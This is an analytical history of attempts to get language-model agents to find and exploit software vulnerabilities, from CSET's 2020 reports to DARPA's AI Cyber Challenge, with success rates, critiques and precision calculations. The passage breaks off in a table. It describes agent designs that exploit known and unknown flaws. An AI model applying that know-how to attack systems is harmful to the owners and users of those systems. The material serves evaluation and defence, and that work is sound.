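CSET published two reports on machine learning and hacking, both subtitled "Hype and Reality". In *Automating Cyber Attacks*, Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues (2020) went through an attack stage by stage, from choosing a target to stealing or destroying its data, and assessed what machine learning would add to the automation attackers already had. They found that it would add very little at many stages. Free tools already offered thousands of ready-made exploits for known vulnerabilities and could match them to a target automatically.

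The best example Buchanan's team gave was NotPetya, a 2017 Russian attack that did billions of dollars of damage around the world. It spread by itself, using a common password-stealing tool and a vulnerability that was already public. The team doubted that a state seeking similar destruction would bother to develop anything more complicated. They expected attackers to adopt machine learning only where it was simpler, cheaper or more effective than their existing methods.

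This is a strong argument about whether attacks would rise, but it has little bearing on whether AI would find bugs. Buchanan and colleagues were more open on that question. They listed vulnerability discovery among the techniques they expected to benefit from AI, because it involves a lot of data and rewards pattern recognition, though they called this "a matter of continued debate". At the time, people still did most of the work of turning an unknown flaw into an exploit.

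They also named three obstacles to using machine learning in attacks:

- It needs data, and an attacker may have to break into a network to get data about it, by which point much of the machine learning is unnecessary.
- Opponents can fool machine-learning systems, for example by tampering with their training data.
- Few people understood both machine learning and hacking.

The shortage of data is a problem for an attacker who wants to imitate normal traffic on a company's network. It matters much less for finding bugs in open-source software, since anyone can download the code.

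Buchanan's team said attackers would have more reason to switch to machine learning if existing automation became less effective or if machine learning became easier to use. In the longer run, the team thought reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, could reshape how attackers plan and carry out operations. This would happen faster with realistic simulations of large networks for programs to practise in, and with further progress by such programs in complex environments.

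Buchanan's team thought it "imprudent to rule out" a usable reinforcement-learning system for attackers within a few years, because AI had advanced faster than expected before. Many experts had doubted that a computer would soon beat the best human players at the board game Go, and some thought it was a decade away, but Google's DeepMind did it less than two years later. In the video game StarCraft II, progress that was forecast to take five years took eighteen months.

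In *Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser and Garriott (2021) examined how machine learning could help defenders. They observed that specialists broadly agreed it was useful but disagreed over whether it would transform security. They would call it transformative only if it reduced the number of threats that people must deal with and kept it down, or meaningfully changed how defenders work. Spam filters had used machine learning for almost twenty years and could hardly have coped without it, yet attacks in general had not become noticeably rarer. They expected future gains to be "incremental rather than transformative" too, unless there were major breakthroughs.

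They saw bug finding as one of the most promising areas. In one comparison they cited, NeuFuzz, a fuzzer with a neural network, found three times as many crash-causing inputs as an adapted open-source fuzzer. But Mayhem had found its bugs without machine learning in 2016, and experts disagreed about whether machine learning would matter more if that contest were repeated. Programs that used reinforcement learning to probe a network for weaknesses had typically been trained on simulations of around ten machines. Larger networks quickly required too much computing power to be practical.

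Musser and Garriott attached two caveats to their conclusion. A fundamental breakthrough, such as a way to simulate complicated networks with fewer resources, could overturn it. Machine learning could also have a large effect by making a neglected defence easy to use, even if the underlying technology was unremarkable. Perhaps only 25% of organisations used honeypots, decoy computers that attract intruders and waste their time, while more than 90% used antivirus software. Software that set up convincing decoys automatically might therefore change attackers' behaviour more than a better virus scanner would.

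A forecast of slow change "barring breakthroughs" is consistent with almost any outcome. Both CSET teams made their forecasts more specific by describing the breakthroughs they had in mind, but these mostly concerned reinforcement learning and simulated networks. They discussed language models mainly as tools for writing prose. Buchanan's team thought GPT-3 could help attackers write spear-phishing emails, and Musser and Garriott added that defenders could use it to produce fake documents to mislead intruders.

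### Schneier's longer view

Between the two reports, Bruce Schneier made a much broader prediction in *The Coming AI Hackers*, an essay published by Harvard's Belfer Center in April 2021. He treated hacking as something people can do to any system of rules. A tax code has loopholes its drafters never intended, much as a program has vulnerabilities, and accountants and lawyers search for them. Schneier expected AI systems to find such loopholes in tax law, financial regulation and political processes, at a speed and scale that institutions could not match.

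He thought that reading code line by line was tedious work that suits computers, and that AI would eventually become good at it. He expected attackers to benefit at first, especially from flaws in old products that nobody could patch, but defenders to gain more in the long run, because companies could run the same tools on new software before selling it. Laws, by contrast, have no equivalent of an automatic update, and a legislature may need years to close a loophole.

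Schneier did not tie all this to a particular year, but he argued that most of the hacks he described needed no major research breakthrough and that some were already happening. His disagreement with CSET was mostly about time. CSET's researchers concentrated on what attackers and defenders would find worth using over the next several years, while Schneier asked where the technology would lead if it kept improving. In June, Schneier reprinted Musser and Garriott's conclusions in a blog post, *The Future of Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2021), without disputing any of them.

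### OpenAI tests Codex

A month later OpenAI described Codex, a GPT model further trained on public code from GitHub. Codex could often write a short program from an English description, at about the level of an easy question in a programming job interview. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen and colleagues (2021) also tested whether Codex could find vulnerabilities.

Codex performed worse than even rudimentary static analysis tools, and the researchers found no case where using it gave better or more efficient results. They published no figures for this comparison, so outsiders could not tell how large the gap was or use it as a baseline for the next model.

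Chen and colleagues did not expect the gap to last. They wrote that they expected "sufficiently capable models" to excel at finding logic flaws, which static analysis often misses because they depend on what the program is for. For example, a website may check that a visitor has logged in and then show them another customer's records. Every line of code may look correct, and only someone who knows which records each customer should see would notice the mistake. The researchers gave no date, but this was a clear prediction from an AI laboratory that models of this type would learn to find vulnerabilities. OpenAI had not made such a prediction when it withheld GPT-2.

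The team also found that Codex could write components that might be useful in malicious software but was poor at writing complete malicious programs. They judged that it did not materially lower the barrier to making them. OpenAI monitored online forums, as it had after GPT-2, and saw enthusiasm for automating programming but no discussion of using language models to develop malware.

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI had assessed the risks of offering Codex to customers. Miles Brundage, who had led the Malicious Use report, was a co-author. The paper focused on how Codex wrote code, but the limits it described help explain why Codex was poor at finding bugs. Codex could usually keep track of how two or three variables affected one another, but struggled with four or more. It also did poorly on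 programs in which several processes run at once, and on tasks that involved several parts of a program. Many real vulnerabilities arise from such interactions between distant pieces of code. Changing one word of the request could also turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

OpenAI's researchers were more concerned that Codex would create vulnerabilities than find them. It had learned from public code, much of it insecure. When Chen's team asked for code to set up encryption, Codex models frequently chose clearly unsafe settings, and larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones. Khlaaf and colleagues also considered the risk that Codex would add more defects when a programmer gave it code with a subtle bug. Without safeguards, they rated this risk "unacceptable", their most serious category. One safeguard they proposed was to check Codex's output with static analysis, which had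 been better than Codex at finding bugs.

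## 2023 to mid-2024, the first tests of GPT-4 and the dispute over their results

Codex had done badly at finding bugs in 2021. OpenAI hired outside security experts to test GPT-4, which it announced in March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), they found that GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code was short enough to fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once, but did poorly at building exploits for them. OpenAI judged that GPT-4 did not improve on existing tools for exploiting vulnerabilities and was less effective than those tools at finding new ones. It blamed the small context window and the model's tendency to make things up.

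OpenAI published one example, in which GPT-4 listed five weaknesses in a short program. They included an outdated way of protecting passwords, a database query built from unchecked user input, and a secret key written into the code. Static analysis tools can also look for these familiar patterns. The company gave no success rates, so outsiders again had no baseline for judging the next model.

### What the British government expected by 2025

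In January 2024 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which draws on classified intelligence as well as public research, published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. It predicted that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years, mainly by improving methods that attackers already used. It also estimated how much AI would improve the abilities of three groups of attackers, using four levels, from lowest to highest: minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift.

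| Attackers | Choosing and studying targets | Phishing and other deception | Malware and exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable states | Moderate uplift | Uplift | Realistic possibility of uplift |
| Other capable states, companies that sell to states, organised criminals | Moderate uplift | Uplift | Minimal uplift |
| Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base | Moderate uplift, from a low base |

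The agency thought AI would probably make vulnerability research and exploit development more efficient, but that both would still rely on human expertise in the near term. Any limited uplift was therefore "highly likely" to go to attackers who were already capable. This is hard to reconcile with the table, in which the least skilled group gains more help with malware and exploits than organised criminals do. Perhaps the NCSC meant that novices would gain simple tools that professionals already had, but it didn't explain.

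The agency considered more advanced uses unlikely before 2025, partly because it thought they required good training data. A highly capable state might have enough malware to train its own model. The agency also assumed no significant breakthrough in AI, and warned that one could affect the development of zero-day exploits. CSET had attached a similar condition to its 2021 forecast of slow change.

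The NCSC also noted that attackers were exploiting flaws sooner after fixes came out, and it expected AI to shorten that time further by finding unpatched machines faster. Three months later, four academics reported that GPT-4 could also exploit such flaws without any special training data.

### The Illinois experiments

The four were Richard Fang, Rohan Bindu, Akul Gupta and Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. An earlier paper from the group, published in February 2024, described a GPT-4 agent that exploited 11 of 15 vulnerabilities on websites set up for the test. The group also tried the agent on about 50 live websites that looked old and poorly maintained. The agent found one vulnerability, on a site that held no personal information.

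Chris Rohlf, a security researcher who had once tested web applications for a living, pointed out in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (2024) that ordinary tools had been finding and exploiting the same kinds of flaws for years. He added that the academics had not compared their agent with any of these tools.

The April study, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), used vulnerabilities in real software and included a comparison with existing tools. The researchers collected 15 n-days, which they called one-days. Fourteen came from CVE records, and the other was ACIDRain, a type of attack on databases that thieves had used to take $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange. The sample covered websites, Python packages and software for running programs in isolated containers. Eight of the flaws were rated "high" or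 "critical" in severity. All were in open-source software, and the researchers kept only flaws they could reproduce in an isolated copy of the affected program.

The agent was simple, with only 91 lines of code around the model. GPT-4 chose an action, received the result and then chose the next. It could browse and click through web pages, use a command line, search the web, create and edit files, and run code. Its long prompt included instructions to be creative and not give up. The agent could also read the CVE description of the flaw it was supposed to exploit.

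GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 vulnerabilities, or 87%, in at least one of five attempts. It failed on a website it could not navigate and on a flaw whose detailed description was in Chinese. Its success rate per attempt was 40%. The 87% figure matters more for an attacker who can keep trying without being noticed, and the 40% figure for one who may have only one chance.

The other nine models, GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models, exploited none of the flaws. Fang and colleagues thought this might indicate an ability that had emerged in GPT-4, but they wanted more research. They also found that the weaker models were much worse at using tools, which could explain the result even if GPT-4 had no special talent for hacking. They tested no model from Anthropic or Google, so they could not conclude that GPT-4 was unique. Two popular open-source vulnerability scanners, ZAP and Metasploit, also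 exploited none of the flaws, but the researchers could not run them on several of these.

An average attempt cost $3.52, so at a 40% success rate each exploit cost $8.80. Fang and colleagues compared this with $25 for a human expert, assuming half an hour's work at $50 an hour. They had not timed any experts, and they presented the figures only as rough estimates.

### Using a described flaw and finding an unknown one

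Without the CVE descriptions, GPT-4's success rate fell from 87% to 7%, or one flaw in 15. An attacker who has a description knows that a flaw exists, which program it is in, what type it is and often which part of the program it affects. They still have to work out an input that triggers the flaw, but can usually tell at once whether it worked.

Without a description of the flaw, an attacker must search for it. A website with 20 pages and six plausible types of flaw has 120 combinations to try, and each may need several variations. A failed attempt reveals little, since the flaw may be somewhere else or may not exist. The Illinois agent was bad at this kind of search because it typically picked one type of attack and tried different forms of it without going back to try another type. It averaged 21.3 steps without a description and 24.3 with one, so it did not search longer when the problem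 was harder.

The 87% result is therefore weak evidence about whether AI would find new vulnerabilities, and is more relevant to the danger from n-days. If software can turn a public description into a working attack for a few dollars, users have less time to install the fix. Dark Reading's *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories* (2024) still overstated the result, because 13 flaws from a hand-picked set of 15 cannot represent the thousands published each year. Kang was more careful in the same article, saying, "At the moment, this doesn't unlock new capabilities an expert human couldn't do."

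To limit misuse, Kang also proposed that OpenAI offer a limited model to the public and a second model only to authorised developers, according to the Siebel School's *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites*. AI laboratories later did something similar with restricted models.

### Rohlf's objections

Ten days after the April paper appeared, Rohlf published a second critique, *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), which argued that the paper's sample was small and favoured easy targets. Exploit developers know that old software can be hard to rebuild in the right configuration. By keeping only the flaws they could reproduce, the academics had probably selected simple ones.

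Rohlf's main objection was that the agent could search the web. He found public exploits for 11 of the vulnerabilities, most only a few lines long. The official US vulnerability database linked to them, and its page was often the first result on Google. The academics had pointed out that 11 of the 15 vulnerabilities they tested were published after GPT-4's training data ended, and that the agent exploited nine of those 11. GPT-4 was therefore unlikely to have memorised the answers, but the agent could still have looked them up. Rohlf concluded that GPT-4 was good at combining existing material, but that the tests had not shown it could write exploits itself.

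Nobody outside the group could check, because the researchers had not published their prompts, their code or the agent's output. They had told OpenAI about their findings in advance, and the company had asked them not to release the prompts, but the researchers offered to share the prompts on request. Rohlf thought publishing would have put nobody at risk, since bad actors probably had similar tools already.

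The study's data give Rohlf's argument some support. Without a description, GPT-4 identified the correct vulnerability in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. If the descriptions had helped only by showing the agent where to look, it should have exploited most of the flaws it found unaided. The descriptions, or the web pages they led to, probably helped with the exploits too. The agent may instead have used so much of its limited context window on the search that it had too little left for the exploit.

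Rohlf's own test was much weaker evidence. He gave GPT-4 only the CVE description of one flaw, and it failed because the description omitted a necessary detail that the public exploits contained. He did not report giving it a command line or a copy of the program, which an agent might have used to find the missing detail. A better experiment would have run the same agent with descriptions but no web search, or on flaws with no public exploit. In 2026, the security researcher Sean Heelan ran the second kind of test and reported in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* that agents wrote working exploits for such a flaw.

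Rohlf also claimed that language models helped defenders "orders of magnitude" more than attackers, and that calling them dangerous for security was a "false narrative". He offered no measurements for either claim. Even if the agent had copied every exploit, it had still found the right material, adapted it to a running system and checked the result, which nine other models had failed to do. But attackers already had free tools for exploiting known flaws, as CSET had noted in 2020, so it was unclear how much the agent added to what they could already do.

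Koshy (2024), in *Excellent piece by Chris Rohlf*, recommended the critique to other readers of the security mailing list Dailydave. Another participant replied that what mattered was the speed of exploits compared with the speed of patching, and that the people doing the patching were "on the losing side of this race". Koshy answered that this was probably a separate issue. An academic whom Gregory (2024) interviewed for IBM that September regarded language models as a "co-pilot for hacking" that needed human instructions, and he wondered whether the study's agent had really worked without any.

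### Teams of agents

The Illinois group came closest to an answer in its next paper, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), published in June. The researchers gave their agents no descriptions of the flaws and made sure the agents did not look them up online. They designed the new system to fix a problem with the earlier agent, which tended to get stuck on one idea. A planning agent explored the website and decided what to try and where. A manager agent then assigned the work to specialist agents, most of them built for one type of attack, and passed on information from earlier attempts. Each specialist had five or six documents about its subject.

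The researchers said they tested the system on 15 web vulnerabilities, but their tables list only 14. All 14 became public after the model's training data ended. The team of agents exploited 53% of the vulnerabilities in at least one of five attempts. Its success rate per attempt was 33%, about 4.5 times that of a single GPT-4 agent without a description. When the researchers replaced the specialists with general-purpose agents, or took away the documents, the rate per attempt fell by about three quarters. A later revision of the paper gave a success rate of 18% per attempt and a cost of $24.40 per exploit. Two newer open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, never succeeded.

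The researchers used "zero-day" in an unusual sense, to mean that the agents did not know about the flaws. Every flaw already had a CVE number. *AutoPentest* (2025), a paper on a similar system, hinted at this by putting the term in quotation marks. Schneier (2024), in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, wrote that the models "aren't finding new vulnerabilities", and suggested imagining this ability combined with another AI that could find them.

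Schneier was right that the experiment revealed no new flaw in important software, but it did test part of the skill needed to find one. The agents had to locate each flaw without being told what or where it was, and in one run they exploited a different flaw from the one in the CVE record. But every website in the test was known to contain a flaw, and the researchers had given the agents a working login on at least one. The agents also failed when the vulnerable web address was not mentioned anywhere on the site. The experiment answered Rohlf's point about looking up exploits, but the group again withheld its prompts and code at OpenAI's request, so outsiders still could not check the result.

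Kang told IT Brew that AI developers had gaps in how they tested their models (*Teams of GPT-4 agents prove adept at autonomously exploiting zero days*, 2024). If a person describes a website to a chatbot, the model has only that description to work with, whereas an agent can open the site itself. That same month, Google researchers showed how much this kind of difference could matter.

### CyberSecEval 2 and Project Naptime

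In April 2024, Meta released *CyberSecEval 2*, a set of security tests for language models. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) generated small programs with planted flaws and asked models for an input that would exploit them. The programs were mostly random and new, so a model could not have memorised the solutions. The generator also produced a working answer for each random program, so the task was always possible.

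One test involved buffer overflows, in which a program copies more data into a block of memory than the block can hold and overwrites whatever is next to it. A model scored 0.5 for overwriting a particular number in memory and 1 for changing it to a value in the required range. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 on this test and 0.16 on a harder one with several types of memory error. Meta's researchers concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states", though they expected scores to rise as models became better at coding.

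Sergei Glazunov and Mark Brand of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, thought Meta's test was unrealistically difficult. A model received the whole program and had to reply immediately with the finished input, without writing out any reasoning. Human researchers, by contrast, form an idea, try it, see what happens and try again.

Glazunov and Brand (2024) described Project Naptime, a harness that let models look for vulnerabilities much as human researchers do. A code browser allowed the model to look up any function and see where the program used it. The model could also run Python scripts to do exact calculations and build inputs, and use a debugger to pause the program and inspect its memory. When the model reported success, the harness ran the program to check, so a plausible but wrong explanation did not count. Each attempt had a limit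 of 16 steps, and the researchers ran up to 20 separate attempts because a model rarely abandoned its first idea within a single one.

With Naptime and 20 attempts, GPT-4 Turbo's buffer overflow score rose from 0.05 to 1.00. Its score on the harder memory corruption test rose to 0.76. The table below separates the effect of the tools from the effect of the extra attempts. The memory corruption scores come from a corrected version of the test, where both setups used a memory checker that makes errors easier to detect.

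| Test and model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Buffer overflow, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Buffer overflow, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Buffer overflow, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Memory corruption, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
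| Memory corruption, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Memory corruption, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Memory corruption, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

On buffer overflows, most of GPT-4 Turbo's improvement came from the tools. It scored 0.71 in one attempt with Naptime and 0.20 in 20 attempts with Meta's prompt, all from half-solved problems. On memory corruption, the tools helped much less. GPT-4 Turbo's score from a single attempt with Naptime only matched its score from 20 attempts with Meta's prompt, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse in a single attempt with the tools than without them. Only Gemini 1.5 Flash improved much in a single attempt, from 0.14 to 0.28. The largest gains came from combining the tools with repeated attempts.

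GPT-3.5 gained very little on buffer overflows, probably because it could not reliably use several tools in sequence. This is consistent with its score of zero in the Illinois study. But smaller models could also fail because the prompt was incomplete. Meta's prompt did not mention that the task required exploiting a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence saying so, the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, Google's smaller model, rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

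A poor test setup can therefore hide an ability that a model already has. A low score shows that a model failed with a particular prompt, set of tools and number of attempts, and another team may get a very different result from the same model two months later. This is also a reason to be cautious about the earlier tests of Codex and GPT-4, because OpenAI published few details of how testers used the models.

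Flaws in a test can also make a model look more capable than it is. Many of the programs in Meta's memory corruption test had a safety check that made them crash on certain ordinary characters, so a model could pass without finding the planted bug. Removing the check reduced GPT-4 Turbo's best score from 0.76 to 0.55.

Tools did not always produce a high score. OpenAI gave its next model, GPT-4o, a standard collection of hacking tools and ten attempts at each of 172 problems from hacking competitions. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), it solved 19% of the high-school problems, none of the university ones and 1% of the professional ones. It often started sensibly but failed to change its approach when the first one did not work. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly said that in May 2024 general-purpose AI could carry out simple attacks but not sophisticated ones.

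Glazunov and Brand did not think Naptime was ready to help with their daily work either. Each of Meta's test programs was small, was known to contain a flaw and took its input in an obvious way. In a large real program, much of the work is deciding where to look and understanding what an attacker could control. They continued the project with Google DeepMind under the name Big Sleep, which had found a previously unknown vulnerability in real software by the end of 2024.

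## Mid-2024 to 2025, when AI agents began to find unknown bugs

Most tests of AI bug finding up to mid-2024 used known flaws. Over the next year or so, AI systems found unreported flaws in the database engine SQLite, the Linux kernel and a large number of commercial websites. Four of these results helped change specialists' minds. But the systems had very different amounts of human help, and only some of the groups published how many reports were wrong or what the search cost.

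### Big Sleep and SQLite

Big Sleep used the code browser, debugger and automatic crash check from Project Naptime. Its target was SQLite, open-source software that runs inside a huge number of other programs. SQLite's developers and Google's OSS-Fuzz service had fuzzed it for years. In August 2024, at the semifinal of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, Team Atlanta's system had found a flaw that made SQLite crash. Google's researchers wanted to see if their agent could find something more serious.

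Google Project Zero (2024) announced in November that its AI agent had found a previously unknown bug in SQLite. SQLite sometimes stores −1 where a column number would normally go. One function treated the −1 as an ordinary column number and could write data just outside the block of memory meant for it. An attacker might have used this to crash the program or run their own code. Google reported the flaw in early October, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before the flaw reached an official release.

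The researchers collected recent changes to SQLite, removed the trivial ones, and asked the agent to look for related problems that the changes had left unfixed. They thought this suited language models better than an open-ended search because it started from a concrete theory that where there was one bug, there was probably another like it. The agent ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model that had needed Naptime's tools to do well on Meta's tests. Its first attempt failed because SQLite lacked a component that the test needed. It then used a built-in feature instead and eventually made the program crash. The agent had been vague about what it was looking for, but it explained the cause clearly once it had a crash to examine.

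The bug was only loosely related to the change the agent started from. Google did not publish how many changes the agent examined, how many false reports it made or what the search cost, so outsiders could not calculate the agent's precision.

Google's researchers also tried to find the bug with a fuzzer, which failed to do so in 150 hours of processor time. These results make fuzzing look worse than it is, because the fuzzer they used was poorly suited to database queries, and OSS-Fuzz had missed the bug because its version of SQLite left out the affected feature. The team thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep.

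Outsiders were interested but cautious. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, the security company Trend Micro's programme for buying vulnerability reports, told IT Brew (2024) that the result was impressive but pointed out that the agent had SQLite's full source code. ITPro noted that AI tools had found other types of bug before, and in its headline advised readers not to hold their breath for game-changing tools.

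In July 2025, Big Sleep helped defenders against real attackers. According to The Hacker News (2025), Google's threat analysts had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use a zero-day, but could not tell what the flaw was. They passed their few clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to identify it, again in SQLite. The agent had again started from a human lead, but Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability.

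### Precision in Heelan's repeated runs

In May 2025 Sean Heelan, a security researcher who also built tools around language models, found a zero-day in the Linux kernel with a much simpler setup. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes how he sent code to OpenAI's model o3 without giving it any tools. The code came from the part of the kernel that shares files over a network, where a flaw can expose a machine to attack from other computers.

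Heelan tested o3 on a vulnerability he had already found there by hand. It was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it for reuse. He selected the roughly 3,300 lines of code needed to understand the flaw, told o3 what type of flaw to look for, and asked it to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. He ran the same request 100 times.

o3 found the known flaw in 8 runs and reported no bug in 66. Heelan also counted 28 false reports. (These figures add up to 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report.) The precision was therefore

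8 / (8 + 28) = 22%.

For every correct report, a reader would have to reject 3.5 false ones. If each report takes an hour to check, finding each correct one would take an average of 4.5 hours.

Running the model more times makes it more likely to find the bug but does not raise the share of its reports that are correct. If each run has an 8% chance of success and the runs are independent, 28 runs give a 90% chance of at least one correct report, but they would also produce about eight false ones. In the same test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 runs and the older Sonnet 3.5 in none. Heelan described o3 as two to three times better than Sonnet 3.7, but with so few successes, the difference between 8 and 3 could easily be due to chance.

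Heelan next gave o3 about 12,000 lines, including all the code that handles commands from other computers. It found the known flaw only once in 100 runs. But it also reported a flaw that Heelan had not known about, in the code for logging off. If two connections share a session and one logs off, the other may keep using memory that the first has released. Finding this flaw required working out how two connections could interfere with each other. Four years earlier, Codex had struggled to keep track of more than a few variables.

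Heelan estimated that the larger experiment produced about 50 false reports for every useful one. At an hour per report, a person would need about 51 hours to find the useful one and might give up first.

An automatic check can do much of this work. Suppose it keeps every correct report and rejects a share r of the false ones. The precision in Heelan's two experiments would then be

8 / (8 + 28(1 − r)) and 1 / (1 + 50(1 − r)).

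A check that rejects 90% of false reports raises precision from 22% to 74% in the first experiment, but only from 2% to 17% in the second. The check has to reject 99% of false reports to reach 67% in the second. Searching more code therefore requires both a better check and a better model.

A programmer who writes as noperator tested this idea that summer in *slice*, which combined static analysis with two OpenAI models to look for the flaw that Heelan had found by hand. The static analysis produced 217 candidates, the smaller model reduced them to 9, and the larger model reduced those to the correct one. Ten consecutive runs all found the flaw, at an average cost of $3.35, and only one run returned a second candidate, which noperator had not yet checked. The test was easier than a real search because noperator knew which bug to look for and had written the static analysis query broadly enough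 to catch it.

o3's report on the second flaw made Heelan realise that the fix he had proposed for the first was insufficient. Some of o3's earlier reports contained the same mistake, but others did not. He advised other researchers to start paying close attention. He did not think that models were about to replace experts, but for the first time he thought they were right often enough to be worth using on real problems. He did not publish the cost of his work.

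### XBOW on HackerOne

XBOW sells an AI agent that tests websites for vulnerabilities. In 2025 it entered the agent on HackerOne, where companies invite outsiders to look for flaws in their products, often for a reward. In *The Road to Top 1*, XBOW announced that the agent had reached first place in HackerOne's US ranking. The agent worked on live websites without their source code, so Childs's objection to Big Sleep did not apply to it.

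XBOW said that it had submitted nearly 1,060 reports, and it published how the companies had judged most of them.

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved by the company | 130 |
| Accepted as real but not resolved | 303 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| "Informative", meaning that the company saw nothing it needed to fix | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting a decision | 158 |

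The first five rows total 886 closed reports. Lbath and colleagues count the first three rows as genuine, which gives 641 reports, or 72%. Duplicates belong in a measure of precision because the flaws are real, but reporting them again does not improve security. Without duplicates, 433 of 678 reports were genuine, or 64%. XBOW's own figures contradict its statement that the companies had confirmed every submission as a real security problem.

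The 72% may understate or overstate the agent's own ability. Some of the "informative" reports described real flaws that a company's rules excluded, such as flaws in another firm's software. But XBOW's staff reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne's rules on automated tools required, and may have removed mistakes that the agent would have sent. Staff also helped interpret each company's rules about what outsiders may test. One company that did not allow automatic scanners removed XBOW.

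Almost a third of the genuine reports were duplicates. Outsiders rediscovered the exploits in RAND's study at a far lower rate, 5.7% a year, but many people search the same websites on HackerOne, and a private group had kept the RAND exploits for their value. The XBOW figure still suggests that other searchers could have found much of what the agent found. Its less routine findings included a previously unknown flaw in Palo Alto Networks' remote-access software that affected more than 2,000 machines. Companies rated about a third of its findings over 90 days as high or critical in severity.

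XBOW dealt with false reports with what it calls validators, automatic checks that try to confirm each finding. Some use a language model, and others are ordinary programs. If the agent reports that an attacker could run a script on a web page, for example, a validator opens the page in a browser to see whether the script runs. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, the New York University professor who leads XBOW's AI work, preferred the ordinary programs. NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* quotes him giving reasons "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability". The slice experiment is a small counterexample because a model did the final check, though it was tested on only one known bug.

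XBOW reached first place in the ranking by submitting many valid reports, so its position reflects speed and scale as much as skill. An agent that can test thousands of websites at once has an advantage over a person. XBOW did not say what the search cost, so readers could not tell whether the rewards covered it.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025. *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the finalists' code and records, calls it the largest competition so far for systems that find and fix vulnerabilities on their own. Unlike DARPA's 2016 contest, it used real open-source software, in which the organisers planted flaws. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's technical report, the systems could use the internet during the rounds only to reach approved language models and the files they needed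 to run.

Seven teams' systems examined 54 million lines of code in the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. The agency's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the combined results, and CyberScoop reported which of the real flaws the systems had patched.

| Flaws | Found | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| Planted, semifinal (August 2024) | 37% | 25% |
| Planted, final (August 2025) | 54 of 63 (86%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
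| Real, in programs written in C | 6 | 0 |
| Real, in programs written in Java | 12 | 11 |

(Early news reports gave 77% and 61% for the planted flaws in the final, because DARPA had first counted 70 of them.)

Planted flaws make it possible to measure how many bugs the systems missed, which nobody can know in ordinary software. The 86% is for all seven systems together, so any one of them probably found fewer. The real flaws are better evidence that the systems could find bugs nobody had planted for them, and every team found at least one. The systems patched all but one of the real Java flaws and none of those in C, the language of the Linux kernel and SQLite, although their success rates on planted flaws were similar in both languages. Six flaws are too few to explain the difference.

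DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task and compared this with rewards for outside researchers, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. This comparison makes the AI systems look too cheap, because a company pays a reward only for a real flaw, while a task might not produce one. The $152 also presumably leaves out two years of development. DARPA's announcement did not give the systems' precision, although the scoring rewarded accuracy.

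Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won $4 million. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, came second, and Theori, a team from the US and South Korea, came third. Andrew Carney, who ran the contest for DARPA, said that people in the field had gone from being AI sceptics to "advocates and adopters". Carney had a stake in the contest, as did Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which had each given the teams $350,000 in credit to use their models. But all the finalists agreed to publish their systems as open-source software, so others could test them. Google and XBOW had not made this possible for their own systems.

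### How much of the work was left to people

The four results involved different amounts of human work. Heelan read through many reports, while DARPA's finalists could not touch their machines. In their November 2026 survey, Lbath and colleagues compare such results by how much of the task a person still has to do, on a scale from A0 to A5 modelled on the levels of driving automation. The dates below are when a system first reached each level on real software.

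| Level | What the system does | Finding flaws | Patching flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing | | |
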